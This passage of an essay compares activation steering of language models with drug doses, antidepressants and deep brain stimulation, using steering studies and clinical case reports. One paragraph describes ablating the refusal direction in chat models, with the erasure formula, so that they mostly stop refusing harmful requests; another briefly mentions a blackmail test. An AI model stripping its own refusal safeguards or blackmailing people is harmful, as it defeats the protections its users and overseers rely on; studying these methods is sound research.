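| Hallucination | 57.3 | 91.9 | 98.7 | 88.1 | 97.2 | 94.8 |

We can define the effective strength as the one at which the trait score reaches 50, and the toxic strength as the one at which coherence falls to 75. A trait score above 50 in the table then means an index above 1, provided the unsteered model starts below 50. With a lower score, the trait reaches 50 only after coherence has fallen below 75, if at all.

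On this reading, the ordinary vectors for evil have an index below 1 in all three models, while the sycophancy and hallucination vectors have an index above 1. The controller raises the index for evil above 1 in Qwen and Gemma. The same judge scored both methods, so it can't have been marking evil answers down as incoherent merely for being nasty. The incoherence came from the ordinary vector, much as a crude preparation of a drug may be toxic when a purer one is not.

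A dose that was safe in the trial can still harm new patients. When Jin and colleagues chose strengths on ten questions and tested them on ten others, the trait scores held up. Coherence stayed above 75 for all three traits in Gemma, but for only two in Qwen and one in Llama.

*Steering Might Stop Working Soon* gives another example of an index below 1. It steered Gemma 3 models of different sizes toward saying that a caracara, a kind of falcon, is an owl. Small models said "owl" at strengths that left their coding ability mostly intact, but the largest ones became incoherent before they gave that answer. The post suggests that a specific false fact may be an unusually hard target and describes the experiment as a warning sign rather than a rigorous test.

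### Dopamine and the two inverted Us

The Hill curve only rises, but some drugs help at moderate doses and harm the same ability at higher ones. The standard example is dopamine, a chemical that carries signals between brain cells. It affects working memory, the ability to hold information in mind and use it. According to *The Signaling and Pharmacology of the Dopamine D1 Receptor*, blocking dopamine's D1 receptors in the prefrontal cortex, the front part of the brain, impaired monkeys' working memory, and so did stimulating the same receptors.

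According to *Antipsychotic medications and cognitive functioning in bipolar disorder*, Cools and D'Esposito concluded in a 2011 review of the human evidence that each cognitive function has its own best level of dopamine, so a drug's effect depends on a person's starting level. A dose that impairs someone already at the best level may help someone below it. One experiment with sulpiride, which blocks another type of dopamine receptor, fits this conclusion. The drug sped up less extraverted people on a memory task and slowed more extraverted ones. But *Paradoxical dopaminergic drug effects in extraversion* warns that researchers often bring in the inverted U after seeing their results, and almost any pair of opposite effects can fit one.

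The comparison with drug doses fits capability better than trait expression. Claude 3 Sonnet's MMLU accuracy was highest around zero steering and fell on both sides, just as working memory falls with too little or too much dopamine. The peak need not be at zero for every task, since moderate steering improved Qwen3-32B's travel plans. Bas and Novak found an inverted U in trait expression too, but it is a misleading parallel because that score probably falls only when the text breaks down.

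The dopamine curve doesn't hold for every ability either. Floresco's *Prefrontal dopamine and behavioral flexibility* (2013) reviews evidence that excessive stimulation of dopamine receptors doesn't impair set-shifting, the ability to switch from one rule to another. He proposes a family of curves instead. Describing steered models also takes more than one curve, since instruction-following, knowledge and coherence don't all fail at the same strength.

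*Neuromodulation of prefrontal cortex cognitive function in primates* describes how too much D1 stimulation, for example from stress, can block new input to the monkey's prefrontal cortex, so that the animal repeats the same response. A steered model can fail in a similar way, repeating a few words whatever the prompt. However, the causes may have little in common, and the evidence from monkeys concerns a single brain region.

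### Where the comparison fails

A steering curve has a different shape from a drug's. Taimeskhanov and colleagues predict that the probability of the target concept follows an S shape in the strength itself. The Hill curve is S-shaped in the logarithm of the dose. Writing both with a midpoint θ shows the difference:

Hill: xⁿ ÷ (xⁿ + θⁿ)

Logistic: 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−λ(x − θ)))

The logistic curve is the simplest S shape for steering. *Exploring Logistic Functions as Robust Alternatives to Hill Functions* (2025), a paper on gene networks, shows that the logistic and Hill curves have the same slope at the midpoint when λ = n/θ. With θ = 1, n = 2 and λ = 2, the two curves give these values.

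| Dose or strength | Hill | Logistic |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | no meaning | 2% |
| 0 | 0% | 12% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 27% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 80% | 88% |
| 4 | 94% | 99.8% |

A patient who takes no drug gets no drug effect, but an unsteered model may already show some of the trait, so the therapeutic index is a poor guide to steering. Suppose two models follow logistic curves with λ = 1 and both break at a strength of 4. One shows the trait in 45% of its unsteered answers and reaches 50% at a strength of 0.2, so its index is 4/0.2 = 20. The other starts at 5% and reaches 50% at 2.9, so its index is 1.4. They tolerate steering equally well, but the first has a higher index because it started closer to 50%, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did in the blackmail test.

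Steering strength can also be negative, unlike a drug dose. In *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (2026), positive strengths moved a model towards the high end of a personality trait and negative strengths towards the low end. To get the opposite effect of a drug, doctors need a different treatment with its own side effects, such as a drug that blocks the receptor.

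A ceiling also means something different for a steering vector than for a drug. A patient at the maximum effect of a painkiller can still hold a conversation, but a steering vector reaches its ceiling past the breaking point, where the model's output no longer depends on the prompt.

A commenter on *Steering Might Stop Working Soon* objects that drugs don't carry specific content. No drug makes people believe that their name is Jonas Jarlsson or bring rabbits into every conversation. The commenter thinks drugs are more like a change in temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its next word. Another commenter replies that dosage, forced changes in thinking and questions of consent are still comparable. Both commenters seem right. The comparison is useful for measuring how much steering is too much, but a vector for the Golden Gate Bridge makes a model talk about a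 particular subject, which no drug does to a person.

Drugs also take time to act and wear off, while steering stops as soon as the experimenter removes the vector. But steering can leave a trace in the conversation. Black and Bloom steered part of a conversation, removed the vector, and asked the model to identify the vector from ten options. The larger model gave the right answer a probability 14 percentage points higher than it did when the researchers also cleared the steering from the earlier text.

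### Prozac and the self

The psychiatrist Peter Kramer's *Listening to Prozac* (1993) popularized the debate about whether a drug can make someone a different person. About four and a half million people had taken Prozac, an antidepressant, by then, according to Fresh Air's *How Psychiatric Drugs Affect Personality* (1993), a radio interview with Kramer. Some of his patients changed in temperament as well as mood. One, whom he calls Tess, became confident and sociable on the drug, and after she stopped taking it she told him that she was no longer herself.

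Kramer wavers about what this means. At times he says that the drug uncovers a true self that illness had hidden. But according to the collection *Prozac as a Way of Life*, he finally takes comfort in the idea that the drug helps people create themselves, without prescribing what the result should be.

In *Human Identity and Bioethics* (2005), the philosopher David DeGrazia argues that drugs such as Prozac can change a person's self-conception without ending one life and beginning another. He thinks talk of "becoming a different person" confuses two questions, whether the same individual still exists and how that individual understands her own life and what matters in it. He also rejects the idea of a fixed true self to be discovered, and holds that the change can be authentic if it belongs to a project the person values.

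DeGrazia's distinction partly works for steering. The network is the same at every strength, so steering doesn't replace it with another. But the distinction doesn't help with the breaking point, since a delirious patient also continues to exist. In delirium, the person loses the ability to have and express a self-conception at all, which is closer to what happens when a strongly steered model starts to loop.

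Steering also lacks the evidence that impressed Kramer. Tess could compare her life on the drug with her life off it, whereas Kocielnik and colleagues could change a model's account of its own boldness by steering it, without changing its bets. Steering does not usually fit anyone's project of self-creation either, because an experimenter chooses the vector. The nearest exception is Black and Bloom's experiment, in which models could steer themselves. In about a thousand runs of ordinary mathematics problems, they never did so unless the task required it. When a simulated user rejected every answer, the smaller model steered itself in up to 68% of runs, which is hardly evidence of a considered choice.

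### A drug that shifts moral judgement

In *Serotonin selectively influences moral judgment and behavior through effects on harm aversion* (2010), Crockett, Clark and colleagues tested whether a drug can change moral views. They gave healthy volunteers a single 30-milligram dose of citalopram, an antidepressant that raises levels of the brain chemical serotonin. They compared it with a placebo and a drug that acts on another brain chemical, and neither the volunteers nor the experimenters knew which treatment was given.

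The volunteers judged dilemmas in which harming one person would save several others. On citalopram, they more often called the harm forbidden, but only when it was emotionally vivid. They also rejected fewer unfair offers in a bargaining game, where refusing an offer costs the other player money. Both effects were stronger in people with more empathy.

Citalopram therefore changed what people said and what they did in the same direction, which most of Kocielnik and colleagues' steering vectors for risk-taking failed to do. The volunteers could still reason about the dilemmas, so this looks like a change of character without damage. But Crockett and colleagues gave a single dose of each drug, so their experiment can't show whether the effect would grow with the dose, level off or reverse, or where any breaking point lies.

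The philosophers John Harris and Sarah Chan objected that people need to be able to harm others. They asked whether Jasper Schuringa, a passenger who overpowered a terrorist on a flight, would have acted if he had been more averse to doing so. *Normal Human Variation* replies that the evidence on citalopram comes from hypothetical dilemmas about innocent victims, on which people disagree anyway. The other passengers held back out of fear, not because they thought it would be wrong to stop the attacker. Harris and Chan's objection would be stronger if a dose made people unable to harm anyone for any reason, but nobody has shown that citalopram does this.

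A later study, *Dissociable Effects of Serotonin and Dopamine on the Valuation of Harm* (Crockett, Siegel and colleagues, 2015), used real stakes by having people choose between money and painful shocks to themselves or a stranger. Citalopram made them more reluctant to accept either kind of shock for money, but it didn't change how painful the shocks felt or how impulsively people chose. Steering studies need similar controls to show that a treatment changed a value without affecting the rest of the decision.

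### Agar on how much is too much

In *Truly Human Enhancement* (2014), the philosopher Nicholas Agar argues that many objections to enhancement are really objections to its degree. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he defines moderate enhancement as raising abilities to levels within or close to what is now possible for human beings, and radical enhancement as raising them far beyond that. Agar accepts some moderate enhancement and opposes the radical kind, partly because he thinks it undermines a person's identity. He admits that the boundary between the two is vague but holds that the clear cases are enough for his argument.

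Agar also denies that a bigger improvement is always better. Some of what we value in running or science depends on human limits, so past some point a larger gain in ability can be worth less to the person who has it. Value then follows an inverted U even while the person's abilities keep increasing.

Agar's critics have two main replies. A reviewer for the Progress Educational Trust, a British charity, argues that he worries too much about enhancing individuals. The reviewer cares about whether the technology reaches the many or a privileged few, and sees nothing to fear in large enhancements if it reaches the many. Transhumanists, who want to go beyond human limits, suggest doing so in a series of moderate steps. Each step stays close to what is possible at the time and raises the level from which the next one starts. Agar can answer that we should measure the total change from where people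 stand now, but then he has to explain why today's limits should be the baseline.

Steering strength doesn't creep upwards in this way, because it is always measured from the same unsteered model. But what is normal for models does change. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 on how much they behaved as if seeking a relationship with the user, and the average rose by almost one point a year on a ten-point scale. The typical 2025 model was about as warm as their Llama model at a steering strength of 0.27, so a level of warmth that was moderate in 2023 would look reserved two years later.

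Their main experiment suggests that Agar's point about degree applies even to models that are not broken. They steered Llama 3.1 70B at five strengths, from cold and formal at −1 to very warm at +1, and coherence showed no significant trend. About 2,000 British adults then each talked to one of the five versions every weekday for four weeks. Participants preferred moderately warm versions to cold or very warm ones. Talking to warmer models also left people sadder when the conversations ended, and a month of use did not measurably improve their wellbeing. A developer could therefore have good reason to limit warmth even when the model's answers are still coherent.

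## The comparison with brain stimulation and brain surgery

Surgery may be a closer match for steering than medication, because a drug spreads through the body in the blood, while an experimenter adds a steering vector at a chosen point in the network. Anthropic made the comparison with surgery when it released Golden Gate Claude, describing the strengthening of the bridge feature as a "precise, surgical change" to the model's activations. It contrasted this with a system prompt, which only asks the model to play-act, and with fine-tuning, which uses extra training data to turn one black box into another. But surgeons can change behaviour in two very different ways, by destroying brain tissue or by implanting a device that someone adjusts afterwards.

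### Destroying tissue and stimulating it

Ablative surgery destroys tissue. In a lobotomy, which the Portuguese neurologist Egas Moniz introduced in the 1930s, the surgeon cut the connections between the frontal lobes and the rest of the brain. It calmed many patients but left many apathetic. A modern capsulotomy, used for severe obsessive-compulsive disorder when nothing else has helped, is far smaller. It destroys a few millimetres of the internal capsule, a bundle of fibres linking the frontal lobes with deeper parts of the brain. Both operations are irreversible.

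In deep brain stimulation, the surgeon implants a thin electrode with at least four contacts near its tip and runs a wire under the skin to a pulse generator, usually below the collarbone. After the operation, a doctor works from outside the body to choose which contacts to use and set the voltage, length and frequency of the pulses. Doctors do this largely by titration, raising a setting step by step while watching the effects. They use stimulation routinely for Parkinson's disease and tremor. In 2017, its only recognised psychiatric use was for obsessive-compulsive disorder, according to *Ethische overwegingen bij de behandeling van psychiatrische aandoeningen met diepe hersenstimulatie* (Leentjens, Horstkötter and de Wert, 2017).

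Language models have a counterpart to ablation too. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), found a direction in activation space that chat models use when they refuse a harmful request. They erased it with the rule

h ← h − ⟨h, v⟩v

where v is the direction, scaled to length 1, and ⟨h, v⟩ is how far the activation h extends along it. An activation that reaches 14 along v loses 14, and one that reaches 3 loses 3, so there is no strength to set. The models then mostly stopped refusing. The researchers could also write the change permanently into the weights, though a developer who keeps a copy of the old weights can restore them, which no surgeon can do with a frontal lobe.

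Adding a vector at a chosen strength is much more like stimulation than surgery, since the experimenter can turn it up or down or switch it off. A conventional stimulator also sends pulses regardless of what the patient is doing, just as the experimenter usually adds the same vector at every token of an answer, whether or not the token relates to the trait. Newer adaptive stimulators respond to the brain activity they record, and activation capping is similar in that it adds a vector only to activations that fall below a threshold.

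Steering is easier to reverse than stimulation. After a stimulator is switched off, a patient's tremor may return within minutes, but other symptoms can take hours, and implanting the device carries a risk of bleeding and infection. After steering is switched off, the model is unsteered from the next token, though any steered text left in the conversation can still influence it.

### How selective "surgical" is

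Neither technique is fully selective, but they miss their targets in different ways. The subthalamic nucleus, a common target in Parkinson's disease, is only a few millimetres across. One part is mainly involved in movement, and a neighbouring part in mood and motivation. Doctors have linked mania most consistently with electrodes that lie too close to the second part, and moving the stimulation to a contact higher up and further out sometimes relieves it.

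Raising the current makes such accidents more likely because a stronger current reaches further. As a rough rule, the current needed to excite a nerve fibre grows with the square of its distance from the electrode. Doubling the current therefore extends its reach by about 40% and nearly triples the volume of tissue affected. At some setting it reaches a neighbouring structure that lower settings did not affect.

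Turning down a brain stimulator can remove a side effect altogether, because the current no longer reaches the tissue responsible. A steering vector keeps the same direction at every strength, so if a fifth of its length points in an unwanted direction at strength 1, a fifth does at strength 10. Turning it down usually only shrinks the side effect, because within the usable range the side effect rises and falls with the intended effect.

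Choosing another electrode contact is like choosing another steering direction or layer, and it can matter more than strength. Nautilus' *Can You Overdose on Happiness?*, an excerpt from a book by Lone Frank, describes the first patient that the neurologist Helen Mayberg and the surgeon Andres Lozano stimulated for severe depression, in 2003. At the lowest contact, 9 volts had no effect. At 6 volts on the next contact, half a millimetre higher, the patient asked whether they were doing something to her and described a great calm, like finding the first shoots of spring. The feeling vanished when they switched the current off. This is one patient's report from an operating theatre, but suggestion is a less likely explanation because the team had told her not to expect anything in particular.

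### A patient with no good setting

Two case reports show what can happen when doctors adjust a person's mood and judgement by changing the settings of a brain stimulator. The first, *Manipulation of mental competence* (Leentjens, Visser-Vandewalle and colleagues, 2004), describes a 62-year-old man in the Netherlands who had received electrodes in the subthalamic nucleus for advanced Parkinson's disease. Three years later he entered hospital in a manic state caused by the stimulation, which a mood stabiliser didn't relieve. He was chaotic and megalomaniac, had run up serious debts, and was no longer mentally competent.

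*Moral Enhancement: Do Means Matter Morally?* (Focquaert and Schermer, 2015) gives more of the patient's history. He had begun a relationship with a married woman and spent much of his savings on clothes and parties. He took out several mortgages to buy houses, bought new cars, had accidents, and lost his driving licence for a time. He denied that anything about him had changed while the stimulator was on, but when it was off he admitted that he had been ill and that his judgement had been impaired.

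Adjusting the stimulator restored the patient's normal mood and insight, but his movement became so poor that he was bedridden. The doctors found no intermediate setting that avoided both the mania and the immobility. In drug terms, the therapeutic index had fallen to about 1. He could live in a nursing home, mentally clear but hardly able to move, or on a chronic psychiatric ward, manic but able to move and look after himself reasonably well.

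The doctors judged him competent to decide about his own treatment when he was not being stimulated. In that state he chose the stimulation and the mania, and they had him legally committed to a psychiatric hospital, as he wished.

In Leentjens and colleagues' 2017 account, the margin narrowed gradually as the disease progressed, until no setting was acceptable on both counts, although the device was the same. A usable range therefore depends on both the brain and the current. Likewise, a steering range measured on one model can't simply be carried over to its successor.

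### A patient who asked for more

The second patient's stimulation was working rather well, but he wanted a different setting. He was a 33-year-old German with severe obsessive-compulsive disorder and generalised anxiety, and the neurologist Matthis Synofzik described his case with Thomas Schlaepfer and Joseph Fins in "How Happy Is Too Happy?" (2012). His electrodes were in the nucleus accumbens, a central part of the brain's reward system. When the patient came to the hospital in Tübingen for a new battery, Synofzik tried settings from 1 to 5 volts and asked him to rate his state at each on a scale from 1 to 10. Nautilus gives these results.

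| Voltage | Happiness | Anxiety | What the patient or doctor said |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 2 | 8 | little effect |
| 2 | 3 | 6 | somewhat better |
| 3 | roughly normal | roughly normal | the setting they agreed on |
| 4 | 10 | none | "like being high on drugs" |
| 5 | "fantastic but a bit too much" | 7 | ecstasy almost out of control |

The next day, before going home, the patient asked for a higher voltage so he could be a little happier in the coming weeks. Synofzik refused. He argued that permanent rapture might not be healthy, and that a person should have room for natural ups and downs and be able to experience good events as good. The patient gave in and agreed to regular check-ups, but he soon stopped coming and disappeared.

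The patient's anxiety fell to nothing at 4 volts and shot up at 5, so something went wrong between those settings. The ratings were the best possible at 4 volts, and an experimenter looking for the highest happiness with acceptable anxiety would have chosen that setting. The doctor, Synofzik, settled on 3 volts for reasons the ratings didn't measure, including the life of a 5,000-dollar battery.

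Synofzik and his colleagues objected to raising someone's happiness in this way because nobody had shown it to be beneficial, it could do serious harm, and the treatment was expensive, but they didn't think it was wrong in itself. They also compared the stimulator to a pacemaker, whose settings patients don't choose. Frank answers that few people understand how to regulate a heartbeat, but everyone is an expert on their own mood. Her point is strong for the patient at 3 volts, when his mood was normal and he clearly remembered the day before, but it would be weaker for him at 5 volts.

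### Which state's judgement counts

In the Dutch case, the doctors followed the patient's choice even though it led to a state in which he couldn't judge for himself. In the German case, the doctors overruled a patient they considered to be in a normal state. Asking the person in their clearest state is therefore a starting point, but someone still has to decide how much weight to give the answer.

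Meier and D'Sa (2025), in *On/Off-Discrepancies in medical decision-making*, separate a treatment's effect on whether a patient is able to make later decisions from its effect on which option an able patient picks. They propose using the reversibility of stimulation to obtain more authentic preferences. But the unstimulated state isn't neutral either. The Dutch patient made his choice while bedridden, which may have made the loss of movement seem worse than the loss of judgement. If he had been on the ward with a clear mind, he might have felt the opposite.

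Experimenters can run the steered and unsteered models side by side and ask the unsteered one to judge the other's answers. But the unsteered model's approval doesn't have the authority of a competent patient's. Training gave the model one set of preferences, and changing its character means replacing some of them, so a judge faithful to the original preferences might reject every changed character, even one that isn't broken.

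Medicine avoids this by testing how people decide rather than what they decide. Under a widely used standard that the psychiatrist Paul Appelbaum and the psychologist Thomas Grisso set out in 1988, doctors assess whether patients can understand the relevant information, appreciate that it applies to them, reason with it and express a choice. Patients can pass even if their doctors think their choice is foolish. An equivalent test for a steered model would not measure how far its preferences had moved. For example, when steering made Qwen3-32B impatient, the model still weighed the size of a reward against the delay, so it would probably pass the reasoning part of the test even though it took the money sooner.

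### Whether stimulation changes personality

Philosophers disagree about whether changes like these threaten a person's identity. As with Prozac, the same individual is still there, but Leentjens and colleagues point out that the person's narrative identity changes, meaning their self-image, biography, values, roles and habits.

Marya Schechtman's narrative account has been the main influence here. She asks which actions, beliefs, desires and traits belong to a given person, which she calls the characterization question. Her answer is those that fit into the person's own story of their life. The person must be able to explain the story when asked, and it must broadly agree with the facts. If a man insists that he is unchanged while buying houses on credit, his story conflicts with the facts. Golden Gate Claude, which denied having mentioned the bridge right after mentioning it, would fail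 the same requirement.

Schechtman grants that relief from depression through brain stimulation can be so sudden and deep that it seems to end one life story and start another, about a happy person. But she doesn't conclude that stimulation destroys identity, because she thinks people can work even dramatic changes into a single story if they understand them, expect them and have support.

In "I Am Who I Am" (2013), Françoise Baylis calls the claim that brain stimulation threatens identity deeply problematic. If it means that identity should stay fixed, it is false, because identities constantly form and change in relation to other people. If any dramatic event in a life story counts as a threat, the claim is true but trivial. It can also be mistaken about the cause, since other people's attitudes to disability may do more harm to a patient's identity than the device does. Where stimulation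 badly disrupts a life, Baylis thinks we should ask what it has done to the person's agency, or their ability to act for themselves.

Baylis's suggestion fits steering well. There may be no useful answer to whether a steered model is still "the same character", as Parfit's spectrum suggests, but we can often tell whether it can still do what it sets out to do.

The evidence behind all of this is thin. Frédéric Gilbert, John Noel Viaña and Christian Ineichen argued in 2018 that the claim that stimulation changes personality had become a bubble. Ethicists had written far more papers than clinicians had done primary studies, and many relied on the same few striking cases, such as a patient who felt like an electric doll. Pugh, Pycroft and colleagues (2018), in *Evidence-Based Neuroethics, Deep Brain Stimulation and Personality*, accept that ethical claims should match the evidence but want to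 scale back the claim about personality without dismissing it. Leentjens and colleagues say such bubbles form partly because doctors tend to publish cases with remarkable outcomes, which makes case reports and small series a poor guide to how often an effect occurs. They support a proposal to record every patient in registers.

The two cases above show that a shrinking margin and a disputed setting can occur, but not that they are common. Steering research has better data on frequency, because an experimenter can run hundreds of prompts at every strength and count the failures.

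### Passive treatments and unnoticed changes

Focquaert and Schermer accept that stimulation isn't wrong in itself, but argue that it carries a particular risk to identity. They distinguish active interventions, which work only through the person's own effort, from passive ones, which work without it. A person in cognitive behavioural therapy has to practise, and can drop the therapy or resist a change that feels wrong while it is happening. Stimulation stops a tremor without any effort from the patient. Neurofeedback, in which people learn to influence their own brain activity by watching a display of it, falls in between.

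They think this matters because a passive change can arrive all at once, leaving the person no chance to accept some of it and reject the rest. It can also go unnoticed. They call such unnoticed changes concealed and consider them the more serious problem. For example, a patient may become slightly more irritable after an operation, and the family notices before the patient does. The new trait then becomes part of the patient's life without the patient having approved of it. They suggest telling patients beforehand that others may see changes the patients miss, and pointing these out in counselling afterwards.

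Someone could object that ordinary life also changes people's characters without their consent. Focquaert and Schermer themselves mention that bereavement can make a cheerful person anxious. They would reply that such changes leave a person time to reflect. That is often true, but then what matters is how fast the change happens and whether the person is aware of it. A stimulator that a doctor turns up slowly over months, with the family watching, might be better in both respects than a sudden loss.

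Like bypassing reasons, passivity can't locate the breaking point, because steering is equally passive at every strength. Concealment is more useful. Claude Opus 4.1 missed weak additions to its activations, and some vectors changed how a model gambled but hardly changed how it described its appetite for risk. A model is therefore least likely to notice or report mild changes that leave its text fluent, and a coherence judge also finds no problem with that text. If hidden changes are the main threat to a character, that threat is greatest far below the breaking point.

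Warning the model in advance has some effect, as it did when the warning was in Llama 3.3 70B's prompt. But unlike a patient, the model can't respond to the warning by refusing the treatment.

### How psychiatry separates delirium from changed personality

Psychiatrists regularly have to decide whether a patient's personality has changed or the patient is too confused for their personality to show. The fifth edition of the American Psychiatric Association's *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual* (DSM-5) includes a diagnosis called personality change due to another medical condition. It requires a lasting personality disturbance that differs from the person's earlier characteristic pattern and results directly from a medical condition, such as a head injury. The disturbance must cause distress or impairment, and no other mental disorder may explain it better. Doctors can't give the diagnosis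 if the disturbance occurs only during a delirium.

Delirium is a disturbance of attention and awareness that develops over hours or days, tends to fluctuate, and comes with other problems such as disorientation or memory loss. Suppose an elderly man with a severe infection accuses the nurses of poisoning him, then is courteous again a week later, as he usually is. His personality hasn't changed. But if he were still suspicious months after his attention had recovered, it might have. A change that appears during delirium can still count as a personality change if it continues afterward.

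The rule is to assess attention first and consider personality only in periods when attention is intact, so it doesn't place changed and broken at two points on one scale. A version for steering would be that a vector has changed a model's character only if the change also appears at strengths where the model passes tests of coherence and capability unrelated to the trait. Results from earlier experiments can be sorted this way.

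| Steering | Did the trait appear while the output was sound? | Under the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet, opinions on abortion | Yes, while MMLU accuracy stayed roughly flat | Changed character |
| Summaries, toxicity | No, the text was already poor | No change shown |
| Qwen 8B, evil, ordinary vector | Hardly, at most 3.3 out of 100 | No change shown |
| Qwen 8B, evil, trained controller | Yes, up to 71.5 out of 100 | Changed character |

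The last two rows concern the same trait in the same model, so the rule's result applies only to a particular way of steering and doesn't show whether the model could have the character at all. That seems right, since a feverish patient's ravings don't show what the patient could become either.

### Where the rule doesn't carry over

Doctors apply the rule across time by waiting for the delirium to clear and seeing what changes remain. A steering vector's effects end when an experimenter removes it, so for steering the rule has to compare strengths instead of periods. But a patient has one continuous history during and after a delirium, while different steering strengths are alternative conditions. A clear change of character at strength 2 shows that the vector can produce such a change, but not that the model still has a character at strength 5.

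Doctors can also test attention with tasks that don't depend on personality, such as reciting the months of the year backwards. Coherence judges are less neutral because they may mark an answer down for being nasty. Simple tasks unrelated to the trait, such as copying a sentence or following an arbitrary instruction over several turns, would be closer to the doctors' test. Golden Gate Claude might do badly at following such an instruction, even though its sentences were fluent, because it couldn't keep the bridge out of a game whose one rule was to avoid it.

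The Dutch patient is a problem for the rule even in medicine. Psychiatrists class mania as a disturbance of mood, not as delirium or a change of personality. His attention may have been intact, since he could arrange mortgages, but the doctors found him incompetent. A model with one overpowering preoccupation can likewise fail badly without being confused.

Dementia makes the line between a changed character and a broken one even harder to draw. DSM-5 excludes the diagnosis of personality change due to another medical condition during delirium but allows it alongside dementia when the personality change is prominent. In behavioural variant frontotemporal dementia, loss of inhibition or empathy is often the earliest sign, and memory may remain fairly good at first. The patient's personality has changed because the brain is failing, so a doctor doesn't have to choose between the two descriptions.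 A test of general knowledge might show little decline in the early stages, as MMLU did for some steered models that had already become worse at mathematics.
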